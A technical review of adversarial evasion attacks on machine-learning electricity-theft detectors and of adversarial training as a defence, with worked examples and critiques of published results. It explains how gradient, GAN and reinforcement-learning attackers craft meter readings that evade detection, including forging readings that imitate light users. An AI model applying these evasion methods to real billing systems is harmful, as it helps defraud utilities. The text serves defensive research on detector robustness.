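DeepFool's samples transferred only to the feed-forward network. Like the smallest changes that Szegedy and colleagues found for images, they barely cross the decision boundary of the attacker's model. SearchFromFree, Li and colleagues' own attack, lets the reported total grow beyond the point where the attacker's model first classifies the readings as normal, and its samples transferred to all three networks. An earlier version penalized larger bills, so the search balanced the chance of evading detection against the cost.

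Iterative attacks can transfer well. In *XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks*, the attacker started from scaled-down readings from honest days and used a convolutional network as the substitute for an anomaly detector. FGSM lowered the detector's detection rate from 97.48% to 51.47%, and BIM lowered it to 46.65%. BIM may have transferred better than DeepFool because it keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, whereas DeepFool stops at the decision boundary.

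Li and colleagues' results show that these classifiers accept readings that hardly any occupied building would produce. A total of 0.02 kWh over a day is an average of less than one watt, and even 2.9 kWh is only about 120 watts. I would not read these figures as a forecast of what thieves could steal, because a utility could catch many such rows by checking for very low totals, though this would also flag empty properties. The networks also classified each day separately, so they couldn't detect that a customer who used 30 kWh last week now reports almost none.

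### Generators that learn to make theft samples

Gradient attacks solve a new problem for every row, while a learned generator is trained once and can then produce samples quickly. One type is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains the generator alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the generator's artificial data from real data, and the generator learns to produce data that the discriminator misclassifies as real.

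Badr, Mahmoud and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Evasion Attack Against Global Electricity Theft Detectors and a Countermeasure*, used a GAN to fabricate low readings. According to *XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks*, 97% of these attacks succeeded against a global detector, meaning one model for all customers. A global detector has to accept the normal habits of small flats as well as large houses, so a heavy user could presumably evade it by sending readings typical of a light user. If so, the samples could be realistic consumption patterns that are false only for the customer who sends them. Training a global detector to reject them might then make it reject honest light users too. A detector for each customer, or for each group of similar customers, would have a narrower range of normal use to compare readings against.

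In *A GAN-Based Real-Time Covert Energy Theft Attack Against Data-Driven Detectors*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2023) have the generator produce changes to readings rather than whole rows. They first extract the features a detection model relies on and give them to the generator. A discriminator that imitates the detector then corrects the changes to make them less conspicuous.

In *Adversarial measurements for convolutional neural network-based energy theft detection model*, Nirmal, Patil and Shinde (2025) describe an Adversarial Data Generation Method that alters honest samples, also draws on existing theft data, and passes on only the results that fool a substitute model. They tested it on the State Grid Corporation of China data against a detector that combines a convolutional network with AdaBoost, which builds one strong classifier out of many weak ones. They reported a success rate of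 94.11%. The method reduced the detector's accuracy from 96.3% to 53.61%, while FGSM reduced it to 63.42%, and 95.82% of the method's samples transferred.

The filtering step helps to explain the high transfer rate, because it removed the samples that failed against the substitute before they reached the detector. Filtering is useful for training as long as somebody also checks that the samples still represent theft, since an honest day's readings with small alterations may still be effectively honest even when labeled as theft.

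Accuracy under attack also depends on how many adversarial samples the test contains. When Nirmal and colleagues made 10% of the data adversarial, accuracy was 85.45%, and at 20% it was 79.43%. If the detector had missed every adversarial sample and performed as before on the rest, accuracy would have been about 87% and 77%. The detector thus failed on nearly all the adversarial samples in both tests, and accuracy was lower in the second because it contained more of them. The attack's success rate is therefore more informative than accuracy.

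Reinforcement learning is another way to train an attacker. The attacking program tries changes to the readings and learns from a reward for energy stolen and a penalty for detection. It needs only the detector's decisions or scores, not its gradient. El-Toukhy, Mahmoud and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Evasion Attacks for Smart Grid Reinforcement Learning-Based Detectors*, trained a black-box attacker to modify theft samples and report success rates between 92.92% and 99.96%. Alkuwari, Albaseer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ConvLSTM Model With Deep Reinforcement Learning for Stealth Attack Detection*, object that FGSM and Carlini-Wagner were designed to avoid detection without regard to the bill. They trained an attacker to avoid detection while lowering the reported consumption, and conventional models were only 17% accurate against it.

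Anderson and Yu's attacker makes a series of decisions over a week instead of altering one day at a time. They placed eight customers from the Irish data on a simulated feeder and defended it with two detectors, one based on the feeder's physics and the other a convolutional network. Every half-hour, the attacker saw the power and voltage at every house and the detectors' recent scores, then chose what share of its consumption to hide. It learned to steal less when the scores rose. On average, it stole more than a thief who always hid 70% of consumption but set off about as many alarms as one who always hid 60%. These gains are modest compared with Li and colleagues' results, perhaps because one detector could check the readings against the feeder's physics. A real thief would not see the utility's scores, though Anderson and Yu suggest that a thief could train offline against a set of published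 detectors.

### Choosing samples for training

Speed matters because the developer has to keep making new samples as the detector changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed three methods on a 2015 laptop with a small network for handwritten digits. One sample took 20 milliseconds with FGSM, 110 with DeepFool and over four seconds with the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues. At those speeds, a single pass over the 90,000 theft rows in one of Li and colleagues' datasets would take half an hour, nearly three hours and at least 100 hours, respectively. Current hardware is much faster and meter readings are smaller than images, but the ratios are still a useful guide. BIM and PGD take roughly as long as FGSM multiplied by their number of steps. A learned generator makes samples quickly, but it can go out of date when the detector changes, and retraining it after every update would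 use up the time saved.

Samples that are easy to make are little help if they don't resemble anything a thief would send. Changes to simulated theft days usually keep the shape of a real customer's day, and the developer knows how much electricity is stolen in each one. The search for the cheapest row loses that link to real days and produces extreme readings. These are worth including because they expose large gaps, but a detector trained on them alone might learn little more than to flag very low totals. GANs could in principle supply the most realistic days. Reinforcement learning can represent a thief who adapts over a week, which is impossible for methods that treat each day separately.

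FGSM offers the least variety because it gives one sample for each starting row and budget. DeepFool also gives one, close to the boundary. PGD's random starts give many, all within the same limits. A learned generator may repeat a few successful strategies, and its success rate wouldn't show this. Anderson and Yu found that separate training runs produced different strategies with different profits, so several runs would give a broader set of samples than one.

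If a theft classifier's gradients can be calculated, PGD starting from simulated theft days looks like the best main source of adversarial samples, provided that each sample meets the constraints on readings and still lowers the bill. A smaller number of cheapest-row samples can cover the region near zero. The evidence for learned generators is mostly their success rates against undefended detectors, which don't show that their samples are better than PGD samples for training.

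## Retraining the detector: the procedure and its choices

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For a theft classifier, the procedure looks like this:

1. Start from random weights, or from a detector that can already separate honest rows from simulated theft.
2. Draw a batch of labelled rows, say 32.
3. Choose some of the theft rows in the batch and attack each one with projected gradient descent (PGD), using the detector's current weights.
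4. Set any negative reading to zero, and discard any altered row that no longer lowers the bill.
5. Label the remaining altered rows as theft and put them in the batch in place of the rows they came from.
6. Calculate the average loss over the batch and update the detector's weights once.
7. Return to step 2 with the updated detector. At regular intervals, attack a separate validation set and save the weights.
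8. When training ends, keep the saved version that catches the most attacks at a false alarm rate the utility can accept.

The core of this loop comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which applied it to image classifiers. The check on the bill is specific to meter readings. Starting from a partly trained detector does little harm if the ordinary training was short. In a run of about 150,000 updates, Kurakin and colleagues found no significant loss from using only clean images for the first 10,000. Longer delays lowered accuracy against large perturbations by up to 4%.

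### One update by hand

A detector with four readings is small enough to work through on paper. It computes the score

*z* = 3 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄)

with the readings in kWh, and flags theft when *z* is above 0. The probability of theft that it assigns is *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its loss on a theft row is −ln *p*.

A thief reports four readings of 0.5 kWh. The total is 2 kWh, so *z* = 1 and the detector catches the thief, with a loss of 0.313. Raising any reading raises the loss, so the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with a budget of 0.3 kWh adds 0.3 kWh to each. The total is now 3.2 kWh, so *z* = −0.2 and the detector misses the theft, with a loss of 0.798.

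Training now uses an equal mix of the two rows, both labelled theft. To keep the arithmetic short, only the constant changes. The slope of the loss with respect to the constant is *p* − 1, which is −0.269 for the original row and −0.550 for the altered one, an average of −0.409. With a learning rate of 1, the update moves the constant from 3 to 3.409. The altered row now scores 0.209, and the detector catches it. The missed row contributed about twice as much to the update as the row the detector had already caught.

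This improvement also makes the detector flag an honest household that reports 3.3 kWh, because the household's score rises from −0.3 to 0.109. A thief who adds 0.4 to each reading instead of 0.3 reports 3.6 kWh, scores −0.191 and still passes. The update raises the lowest bill that evades detection from 3 kWh to about 3.41 kWh, which is the kind of gain that Li and colleagues want from a defence.

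The false alarm arose partly because the batch contained only theft. Honest readings would have kept the constant lower. If the household's row is added to the other two, labelled normal and with equal weight, the same update moves the constant only to 3.131. The detector then clears the household, but the altered report scores −0.069 and passes again. Any constant between 3.2 and 3.3 would classify all three rows correctly, so further training could in principle find one, but the range is narrow. A real detector can also change the weight it gives to each reading, which lets it use the pattern of consumption over the day as well as the total.

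### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues expressed the aim of adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, of a type that they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ ∈ *S* of *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*

The symbols have the following meanings for a theft detector:

- θ stands for the detector's weights, which the developer controls.
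- *x* is a row of readings and *y* is its correct label.
- *D* is the distribution that the labelled rows come from, and E is the average over it. In practice, developers average over the training set.
- δ is the change that the attacker makes to the row, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make.
- *J* is the training loss, which is high when the detector gives the correct label a low probability.
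- ρ(θ) is the average loss when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every row.

The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimization outside them. In the example with four readings, *S* contains every change of at most 0.3 per reading. The worst change to the thief's row adds 0.3 to all four readings, which gives a loss of 0.798. Because the detector is linear, FGSM finds this exact change. For a neural network, FGSM and PGD only approximate the worst change, and PGD usually gets closer.

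Training requires the gradient of ρ, which is awkward to compute because ρ contains a maximum. Danskin's theorem allows the developer to find the worst change, hold it fixed and take the ordinary gradient of the loss at the altered row, as steps 3 to 6 do. The theorem assumes a smoother function than most neural networks compute, and an exact maximum, which PGD doesn't guarantee. The loss on adversarial samples nevertheless fell steadily during training in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

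The objective is attractive because it doesn't refer to any particular attack. If the loss were small for every change in *S*, no attack confined to *S* could succeed, whatever method the attacker used. But nobody can calculate the true maximum for a large network. An attack that misses the worst change underestimates the maximum loss, so a weak attack makes a detector look more robust than it is. The objective also offers no protection against changes outside *S*, such as the extra 0.4 in the example.

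### Retraining once or at every update

A simpler scheme is to attack the finished detector, add the successful samples to the training set and retrain once. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) describes retraining a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, against a generator that had learned to disguise malware. After retraining, the detector caught all of the old adversarial samples. But when the attacker retrained the generator against the new detector, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0% within one pass through the training data.

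The example with four readings shows the reason on a small scale. Retraining moved the boundary just beyond the sample in the batch, and a slightly larger change crossed it again. That detector has only one kind of weak point, because a thief can evade it only by reporting more. A network that takes 48 values as input has a curved boundary, and pushing it outwards near the known samples can leave existing gaps elsewhere or open new ones. A new attack uses the retrained network's gradients to search for these gaps, where the thief's bill may be no higher than before.

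A larger fixed set of samples doesn't reliably solve this. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) describes networks that were trained for one more round on 20, 100 or 250 adversarial malware samples, then attacked again. Retraining helped overall, but for some networks adding more samples pushed the misclassification rate back up, to as much as 79%. Networks whose original training data was half malware improved only with 250 samples.

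A developer who attacks the current detector at every update can use the samples that evade it for the next round of training. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) applies this idea to malware, using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to make realistic changes to the data. The attack's success rate fell consistently within a few iterations. Training on gradient-based samples gave little protection against the same attacker, and the paper recommends generating samples with the capabilities one wants to defend against. For electricity theft, gradient-based samples are a better match for a thief who has hacked the meter than for one who bypasses it.

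New samples are not enough if they are always made against the same unchanged model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attempt to protect a private version of Magika, a file-type detector that also has a public version attackers can study. The developers made new samples for every batch, but always against the public version. The private version became more robust to changes of about five bytes, but samples with more altered bytes still fooled it. The larger number of altered bytes may be enough to explain this, since the experiment didn't compare using a fixed model with using one that is updated during training. But samples made against the public version can't reveal new weaknesses that training creates in the private one. An attacker could also copy the defence by training a substitute in the same way and attacking that.

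### One gradient step or many

In 2020, Li and colleagues considered adversarial training as a defence for their theft detectors but tested model distillation instead, arguing that adversarial training works against single-step attacks but poorly against iterative ones. They cited Kurakin and colleagues, who trained a large ImageNet classifier on samples from a single-step attack. This attack resembles FGSM but moves each image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with a budget of 16 on the 255-point pixel scale.

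| Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| The one-step attack used in training | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative version of the training attack | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The training almost eliminated the damage from the attack used in training, but gave practically no protection against the iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative samples. They saw no benefit and suspected that they would need much larger models.

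Kurakin and colleagues found another problem when they trained on FGSM itself. The classifier was then more accurate on FGSM images (87.0%) than on unaltered ones (76.6%). FGSM uses the correct label to calculate a simple, predictable pattern of changes, and the network had apparently learned to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. They call this effect label leaking. It disappeared with iterative attacks, whose changes are more varied. A theft detector with this fault would do very well in an FGSM test but might still miss most other attacks.

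Mądry and colleagues replied in 2017 that training on multi-step samples does make a network resist multi-step attacks. On MNIST, they trained with 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against a stronger version of PGD, with 100 steps and 20 random restarts, the network was still 89.3% accurate. On CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of 2 and a budget of 8, on the 255-point scale. Accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps, which they called "still far from satisfactory".

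The two studies used different data and different networks, so it isn't certain why Kurakin and colleagues failed where Mądry and colleagues succeeded. Network size probably played a part. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained on PGD samples gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images. If a theft detector does the same, a larger network is worth trying before giving up on the method. The difficulty of ImageNet can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training has since produced ImageNet classifiers with 43% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack, although the attack's budget was only 2.

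Li and colleagues' objection therefore holds for single-step training but has little bearing on training with PGD, which was three years old when they wrote. Their results are another reason to use many steps, because DeepFool, an iterative attack, got every row past all three of their detectors when it had full access to them.

More steps make training slower, because with *N* steps each update needs *N* gradient calculations to make the samples and one to change the weights. FGSM training therefore takes about twice as long as ordinary training, and PGD training with seven steps about eight times as long. According to Mądry and colleagues, random restarts add little during training because every image gets a new random starting point each time it comes up. The step size should be large enough for a sample to reach the edge of the budget. Their 40 steps of 0.01 could cover 0.4, more than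 the budget of 0.3.

### Sudden failures of single-step training

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tried to get the benefit of PGD training with only as much computation as FGSM. Their main change was to start the single step from a random point within the budget instead of from the clean image. They trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. All the versions in the table use the same techniques for speeding up training.

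| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

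In Wong and colleagues' own table, PGD training is more than four points ahead of their method, which they describe as equally effective. Their method does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published. The two zeros in the table matter more to anyone building a detector. In those runs, robustness to PGD collapsed suddenly during training, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, and the version with the highest clean accuracy in the table has no robustness.

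Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had already shown how this can happen. A network can reduce its loss on single-step samples by becoming robust, or by curving its loss surface so sharply that one straight step no longer finds a harmful sample. In the second case, which is a form of gradient masking, the loss on the training samples is low but the updates do not remove the real weak points.

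A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD after single-step training with a random start and 30.65% after PGD training, both with a budget of 16/255. They argue that the random start helps mainly because it makes the average change smaller, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a short distance. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to recovery from collapse. In its experiments, FGSM training without a random start remained usable as long as training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began.

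Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed a collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions was 0.82 before the collapse and 0.00 afterwards, so the FGSM attack used in training no longer aligned with PGD. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so ordinary training had almost no signal to correct the drift.

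Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops too far. It fails with plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too, but works with a loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs with this loss collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. Accuracy was 50.45% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

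Other recent methods also come close to PGD training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty methods using the same networks and settings. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% under AutoAttack in 7,027 seconds. FGSM-PGI, a single-step method that starts from perturbations saved earlier in training, reached 49.89% in 2,647 seconds. But NuAT, which scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10, reached only 10.20% on the harder Tiny-ImageNet, where PGD training scored 19.77%. Since performance can change this much between photo datasets, these results are a weak guide to which fast method would suit meter readings.

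Saving computation also matters less for theft detectors than for image classifiers, because a day of half-hourly readings has only 48 values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Li and colleagues trained their detectors on a desktop PC with a single consumer graphics card. PGD with seven to ten steps is practical for detectors of that size and avoids most of the risk of a sudden collapse. Averaging the weights, as in the image work, is also worthwhile because it adds almost no computation, and PGD training without it scored only 44.33% in Pan and Yao's comparison.

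### The perturbation budget

*Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) uses separate symbols for the training budget and the attacker's budget. The distinction is useful because the developer chooses only the training budget. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 was robust up to that value, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it.

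A larger attack budget in training covers more attackers but lowers accuracy on unaltered samples. Magika's accuracy on such samples was 99% without adversarial training, 97% when the training samples had up to ten altered bytes, and below 90% with up to fifteen. False alarms can rise much more steeply. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites a malware detector whose false alarm rate rose to as much as 85% with adversarial training.

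For theft, the bill sets an upper limit on how much the readings can be changed, because a row that no longer lowers the bill isn't theft. If the thief in the four-reading example really used 4 kWh, a budget of 0.5 per reading would reach that limit, and a thief who started by hiding less would reach it with a smaller budget. It is therefore better to limit the bill directly, for example by allowing any change that still hides at least a tenth of the true consumption. The right fraction depends on how small a theft the utility would investigate.

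Kurakin and colleagues recommend drawing a new budget at random for every training sample, because networks trained with a single budget became robust only to that value. Mądry and colleagues kept the budget fixed and didn't have this problem. The difference probably comes from the attack. A single step from the clean image changes almost every pixel by the full budget, whereas PGD from a random start can change each pixel by any amount up to the budget. Wong and colleagues suspect that earlier FGSM training failed because its samples never covered these smaller changes. Their single-step training, which starts from a random point, reached up to 46% accuracy under PGD with a fixed budget. Random budgets therefore seem most useful for single-step training that starts from the clean image.

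### The share of adversarial samples

Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of adversarial images in each batch of 32. With none, accuracy under the one-step attack at the largest budget was 29.7%. Four raised it to 65.8% with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Sixteen raised it to 75.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 78.2% to 77.6%. Making all 32 adversarial gave no further gain and lowered clean accuracy to 76.3%. They chose to make half of each batch adversarial, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done, but gave each adversarial image only 0.3 times the weight of a clean one.

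Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial samples alone, because the min-max objective counts only the worst version of each row. In theft detection, this differs less from training on a mix of clean and adversarial samples. If half of the batch is honest and only theft rows are attacked, at least half of the batch stays clean anyway. It also makes sense to keep some theft rows unaltered, because many thieves will follow a simple rule and never attack the detector.

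Altered rows should replace their originals, because keeping both would increase the proportion of theft in the batch and push the detector towards flagging everybody, much as the theft-only batch did in the worked example. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* avoided this by mixing in enough benign files to keep the original ratio of malware to benign files.

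### Whether to alter honest readings too

The min-max objective treats all classes alike, so it would also alter honest rows to make them look like theft and train the detector to accept them. Security applications are less symmetrical. As *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) points out, a malware author only ever wants a malicious file to pass as benign. *PAD* (2023), another work on malware, therefore gives an objective in which only the malicious class comes under attack. In the notation used above, it is

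minimise over θ: E [ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*) + β · max over *x*′ of *J*(θ, *x*′, malicious) ]

where *x*′ is an altered version of a malicious sample and β sets the weight of robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. With β = 0, this is ordinary training.

The reason to alter honest rows as well is that someone might want to cause false alarms. Madabhushi and Dewri, who study detectors of abnormal power consumption, note that some attacks on the data do cause them. Someone who could tamper with other people's meters might use such an attack to get a neighbour inspected, or to produce so many alarms that the utility ignored them. This requires more access than ordinary theft, for which thieves only need to control their own meter.

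Defending against both kinds of attack can make the detector's task impossible. In the four-reading example, a budget of 0.3 lets the thief raise a report of 2 kWh to 3.2 kWh and lets an attacker lower the honest household's 3.3 kWh to 2.1 kWh. The detector would then have to flag a total of 3.2 kWh and accept a total of 2.1 kWh, which no detector that judges by low totals can do. The better default is to alter only the theft rows. If attackers might realistically try to cause false alarms, the honest rows can be altered too, with a much smaller budget.

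Altering only the theft rows in training may lead the detector to recognise traces of the attack instead of signs of theft, a risk related to label leaking. One way to check is to apply the same attack to honest rows in the direction that makes them look more normal. A sound detector should still accept them, so a jump in false alarms would suggest that it is reacting to the traces.

### When to stop

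Wong and colleagues saved some of their failed runs by measuring accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training data and stopping when it collapsed. Pan and Yao used a separate validation set of 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and kept the version of the model with the highest accuracy under PGD with ten steps. A separate set is preferable because it can also reveal overfitting to the adversarial training samples. It should also be separate from the final test data. The Magika developers chose the version with the highest average accuracy on the test set, which probably makes their reported results slightly too favourable.

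The validation attack needs enough steps. In the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy against PGD with three small steps rose to 86% while PGD with ten steps defeated the network. The collapse took about 75 batches, so a developer who checks once per pass through the data will usually notice it only afterwards. This matters little if the developer has saved earlier versions to return to.

For a theft detector, the validation score should be the detection rate under attack at a fixed false alarm rate. If the developer compared versions by detection rate alone, the highest-scoring version could simply be the one that flags the most customers. In the worked example, raising the constant from 3 to 3.409 caught the altered report only by requiring a higher total.

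## Results on classifiers trained to recognise theft

Since 2023, several research groups have retrained theft classifiers on adversarial samples. Three report success rates of 90% or more against the attack they set out to stop. These figures come from the studies' abstracts, none of which gives a false alarm rate after retraining or mentions a new attack designed to beat the retrained detector.

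### A learned attacker and a ConvLSTM detector

Alkuwari and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and used its samples to harden a detector. The attacker uses deep deterministic policy gradient, which trains two networks together. The actor network outputs an action, which can be any number within a range, such as the amount to take off a reading. The critic network estimates the reward that will follow. Training moves the actor towards actions to which the critic gives high estimates, and corrects the critic when actual rewards differ from its estimates.

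The detector is a ConvLSTM, which combines convolutional filters with long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design that retains information from earlier values.

Conventional models were 17% accurate under this attack. After training on the attacker's samples, the ConvLSTM detected 95.12% of adversarial samples. Accuracy and detection rate are different measures, but they are probably close here. If the conventional models still classified 90% of honest rows correctly, then at most 19% of the test rows were honest and most were adversarial, because a larger honest share would have raised accuracy above 17%.

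The two figures also describe different detectors, which is a bigger problem. The abstract gives no result for the ConvLSTM under attack before retraining, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of network. *Anomaly Detection on Smart Grids With Optimized Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory Model* reports 91.3% accuracy for a ConvLSTM on seven kinds of falsified data, higher than the other models it compared. However, that figure measures how often the detector identified the kind of attack correctly, so mistaking one kind of theft for another counts as an error even though the utility would still have detected the theft.

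The abstract also doesn't state whether Alkuwari and colleagues retrained the attacker after hardening the detector. They probably tested the ConvLSTM on samples from the same attacker that had supplied its training data. If so, the 95.12% shows that the detector learned to recognise the changes that one attacker had learned to make against an earlier detector. If that attacker trained against the hardened detector, those changes would stop earning a reward and it would try others. In the malware experiment with a retrained generator, the retraining undid the defence entirely. An electricity thief might not recover so completely, but we can't tell from the published figure.

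Samples from a single attacker may also lack variety, because once training ends, a deterministic actor always makes the same change in the same situation. Anderson and Yu's separate training runs produced attackers with different strategies, so a second attacker, even without retraining, might get past a detector hardened against the first.

The harm to honest customers could easily outweigh the gain. Suppose 100 of a utility's 10,000 customers use this attack, and retraining raises the number caught from 17 to 95. If the false alarm rate also rises from 5% to 10%, the utility catches 78 more thieves and accuses 495 more honest customers.

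### Detectors that learn from rewards

El-Toukhy and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the detectors as well as the attacker. The detectors are double deep Q-networks. A Q-network estimates the reward for each available action. In a classifier, the actions are the possible labels, so the network estimates the reward for labelling a row of readings "normal" and for labelling it "theft", then outputs the label with the higher estimate. The "double" version uses one copy of the network to pick the best action and another to estimate its value, which reduces the tendency to overestimate rewards.

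The difference between the two values works like the score in an ordinary classifier, so this type of detector has no obvious protection against evasion. The black-box attack succeeded at least 92.92% of the time. El-Toukhy and colleagues then retrained the detectors on the evasion samples the attack generated.

They describe the result as "a degradation in ASR ranging from 1.80% to 9.20%", where ASR is the attack success rate. They probably mean that the rate fell to this range, not by this amount, because they call the defence outstanding, and a fall of at most 9.20 percentage points would have left the attack succeeding at least 83.72% of the time. If so, the hardened detectors caught 90.8% to 98.2% of the evasion samples, a range that includes Alkuwari and colleagues' 95.12%.

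The abstract doesn't mention an attacker that learned against the hardened detectors, so this result leaves the same doubt as the 95.12%. El-Toukhy and colleagues also ran a test that the other abstracts don't mention. They gave samples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to detectors hardened against the reinforcement-learning attacker, and that attacker's samples to detectors hardened against FGSM, but the abstract doesn't give the results. *How to Train your Antivirus*, which studies malware, suggests that training on gradient-based samples would help little against a reinforcement-learning attacker. Good results on FGSM samples would be weaker evidence, since FGSM is a weak attack.

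### Results on the Chinese data

In *Deceptive Maneuvers*, Nirmal and Patil (2024) attacked a detector that combines a convolutional network with AdaBoost, using the State Grid Corporation of China data. They tested the detector on data in which 5% and 10% of the samples were adversarial ones they had generated. Accuracy fell from 96.35% to as low as 89.23%.

That looks like a mild attack, but at most a tenth of the test data was adversarial. If the lowest figure belongs to the 10% test and the detector performed as before on everything else, it classified only about a quarter of the adversarial samples correctly:

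(89.23 − 0.9 × 96.35) / 0.1 ≈ 25%

Nirmal and Patil report that a defence, which the abstract doesn't name, increased adversarial accuracy "by up to 97%" and decreased the attack success rate "by up to 3%". As with El-Toukhy and colleagues, "to" makes more sense than "by". The two numbers add up to 100, so they probably both describe the same result, in which the defended detector misclassified 3% of the adversarial samples. A rise from 25% to 97% would be a large improvement, but it is weak evidence for adversarial training because the defence may have been something else.

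The same researchers, with Shinde, developed a stronger attack in Nirmal et al. (2025), which fooled the same type of detector almost every time. Testing the 2024 defence against this attack would have been a good check on the 97% figure, but the 2025 abstract gives accuracy only for the detector without a defence.

### An attack that survives retraining

Zhang et al. report a much smaller benefit from adversarial training. They designed an attack whose samples stay close to clusters of real data. An ordinary gradient attack only has to push samples across the detector's decision boundary, and may leave them where no customer's readings lie. Zhang et al. add a constraint, based on the overall shape of the data, that pulls each sample towards the region occupied by the class it imitates. They tested the attack on six theft detectors in white-box and gray-box settings.

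Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack by 16.26%. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by the first instead of the original labels, raised it by 9.87%. Both gains were much smaller than those against other attacks. The abstract doesn't give the accuracy before these defences were applied. If the attack had reduced a detector to 20% accuracy, a 16.26% gain would bring it to about 36% if measured in percentage points, but only about 23% if relative.

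A plausible reason for the poor result is that a sample lying among honest rows is hard to reject without also rejecting its neighbours. Training can more easily teach a detector to reject strange readings without rejecting many honest customers, because few of them send such readings. Zhang et al. don't specify in the abstract which samples they used for the adversarial training, and how bad the result is depends on that choice. If the samples came from older attacks, protection carried over poorly to a new one. It would be more worrying if they came from Zhang et al.'s own attack, because the detectors would then have failed to learn even from the kind of sample they would face.

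The researchers' aims probably affect the results too. Nirmal and Patil, El-Toukhy and colleagues, and Alkuwari and colleagues each presented a defence, so they had less reason to look for an attack that would break it. Zhang et al. had less reason to make the defences as strong as possible, because they were presenting an attack. A utility would face attackers who, like Zhang et al., can choose their attack after the defence is in place.

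### When theft looks exactly like honest use

The attack by Badr and colleagues is an extreme case of this problem. *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* describes what appears to be the same attack, in which heavy users of electricity imitate light users. It worked against feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent networks.

Adversarial training does little against forged readings that perfectly imitate honest ones. Suppose 900 small flats honestly report about 5 kWh a day, and 100 large houses send forged rows that look just like theirs. Labelling the forged rows as theft teaches the detector that such a row is theft 10% of the time, so with a threshold of 50% it accepts them all. If the developer adds forged rows until they make up half of the total, the estimated probability of theft rises to about 50%. A small change in the threshold then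 determines whether the detector accepts all the rows or flags them all, including those from the honest flats. More training doesn't help, because nothing in the readings distinguishes the forged rows from the honest ones.

Other information about the customer can help separate honest low readings from false ones. Badr and colleagues proposed a countermeasure along with their attack, and *XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks* cites them for grouping customers by facts such as maximum contracted power, house size and number of occupants. This suggests the countermeasure relies at least partly on such facts, but the citation doesn't show how well it worked or whether it included adversarial training. In the example, a detector given each customer's contracted power could accept 5 kWh from a flat and flag it from a large house. It would still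 raise false alarms about large houses whose owners were away.

Contracted power and house size are safer facts to group customers by than consumption, because hacking the meter doesn't change them. *XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks* groups customers by consumption because its dataset has no information about their homes. A thief who had reported low readings from the start would therefore end up among the light users, where low readings look normal. Grouping can also help against ordinary evasion attacks. *Clustering and Ensemble Based Approach* found that a detector for each group was both more robust and more accurate than one detector for everybody.

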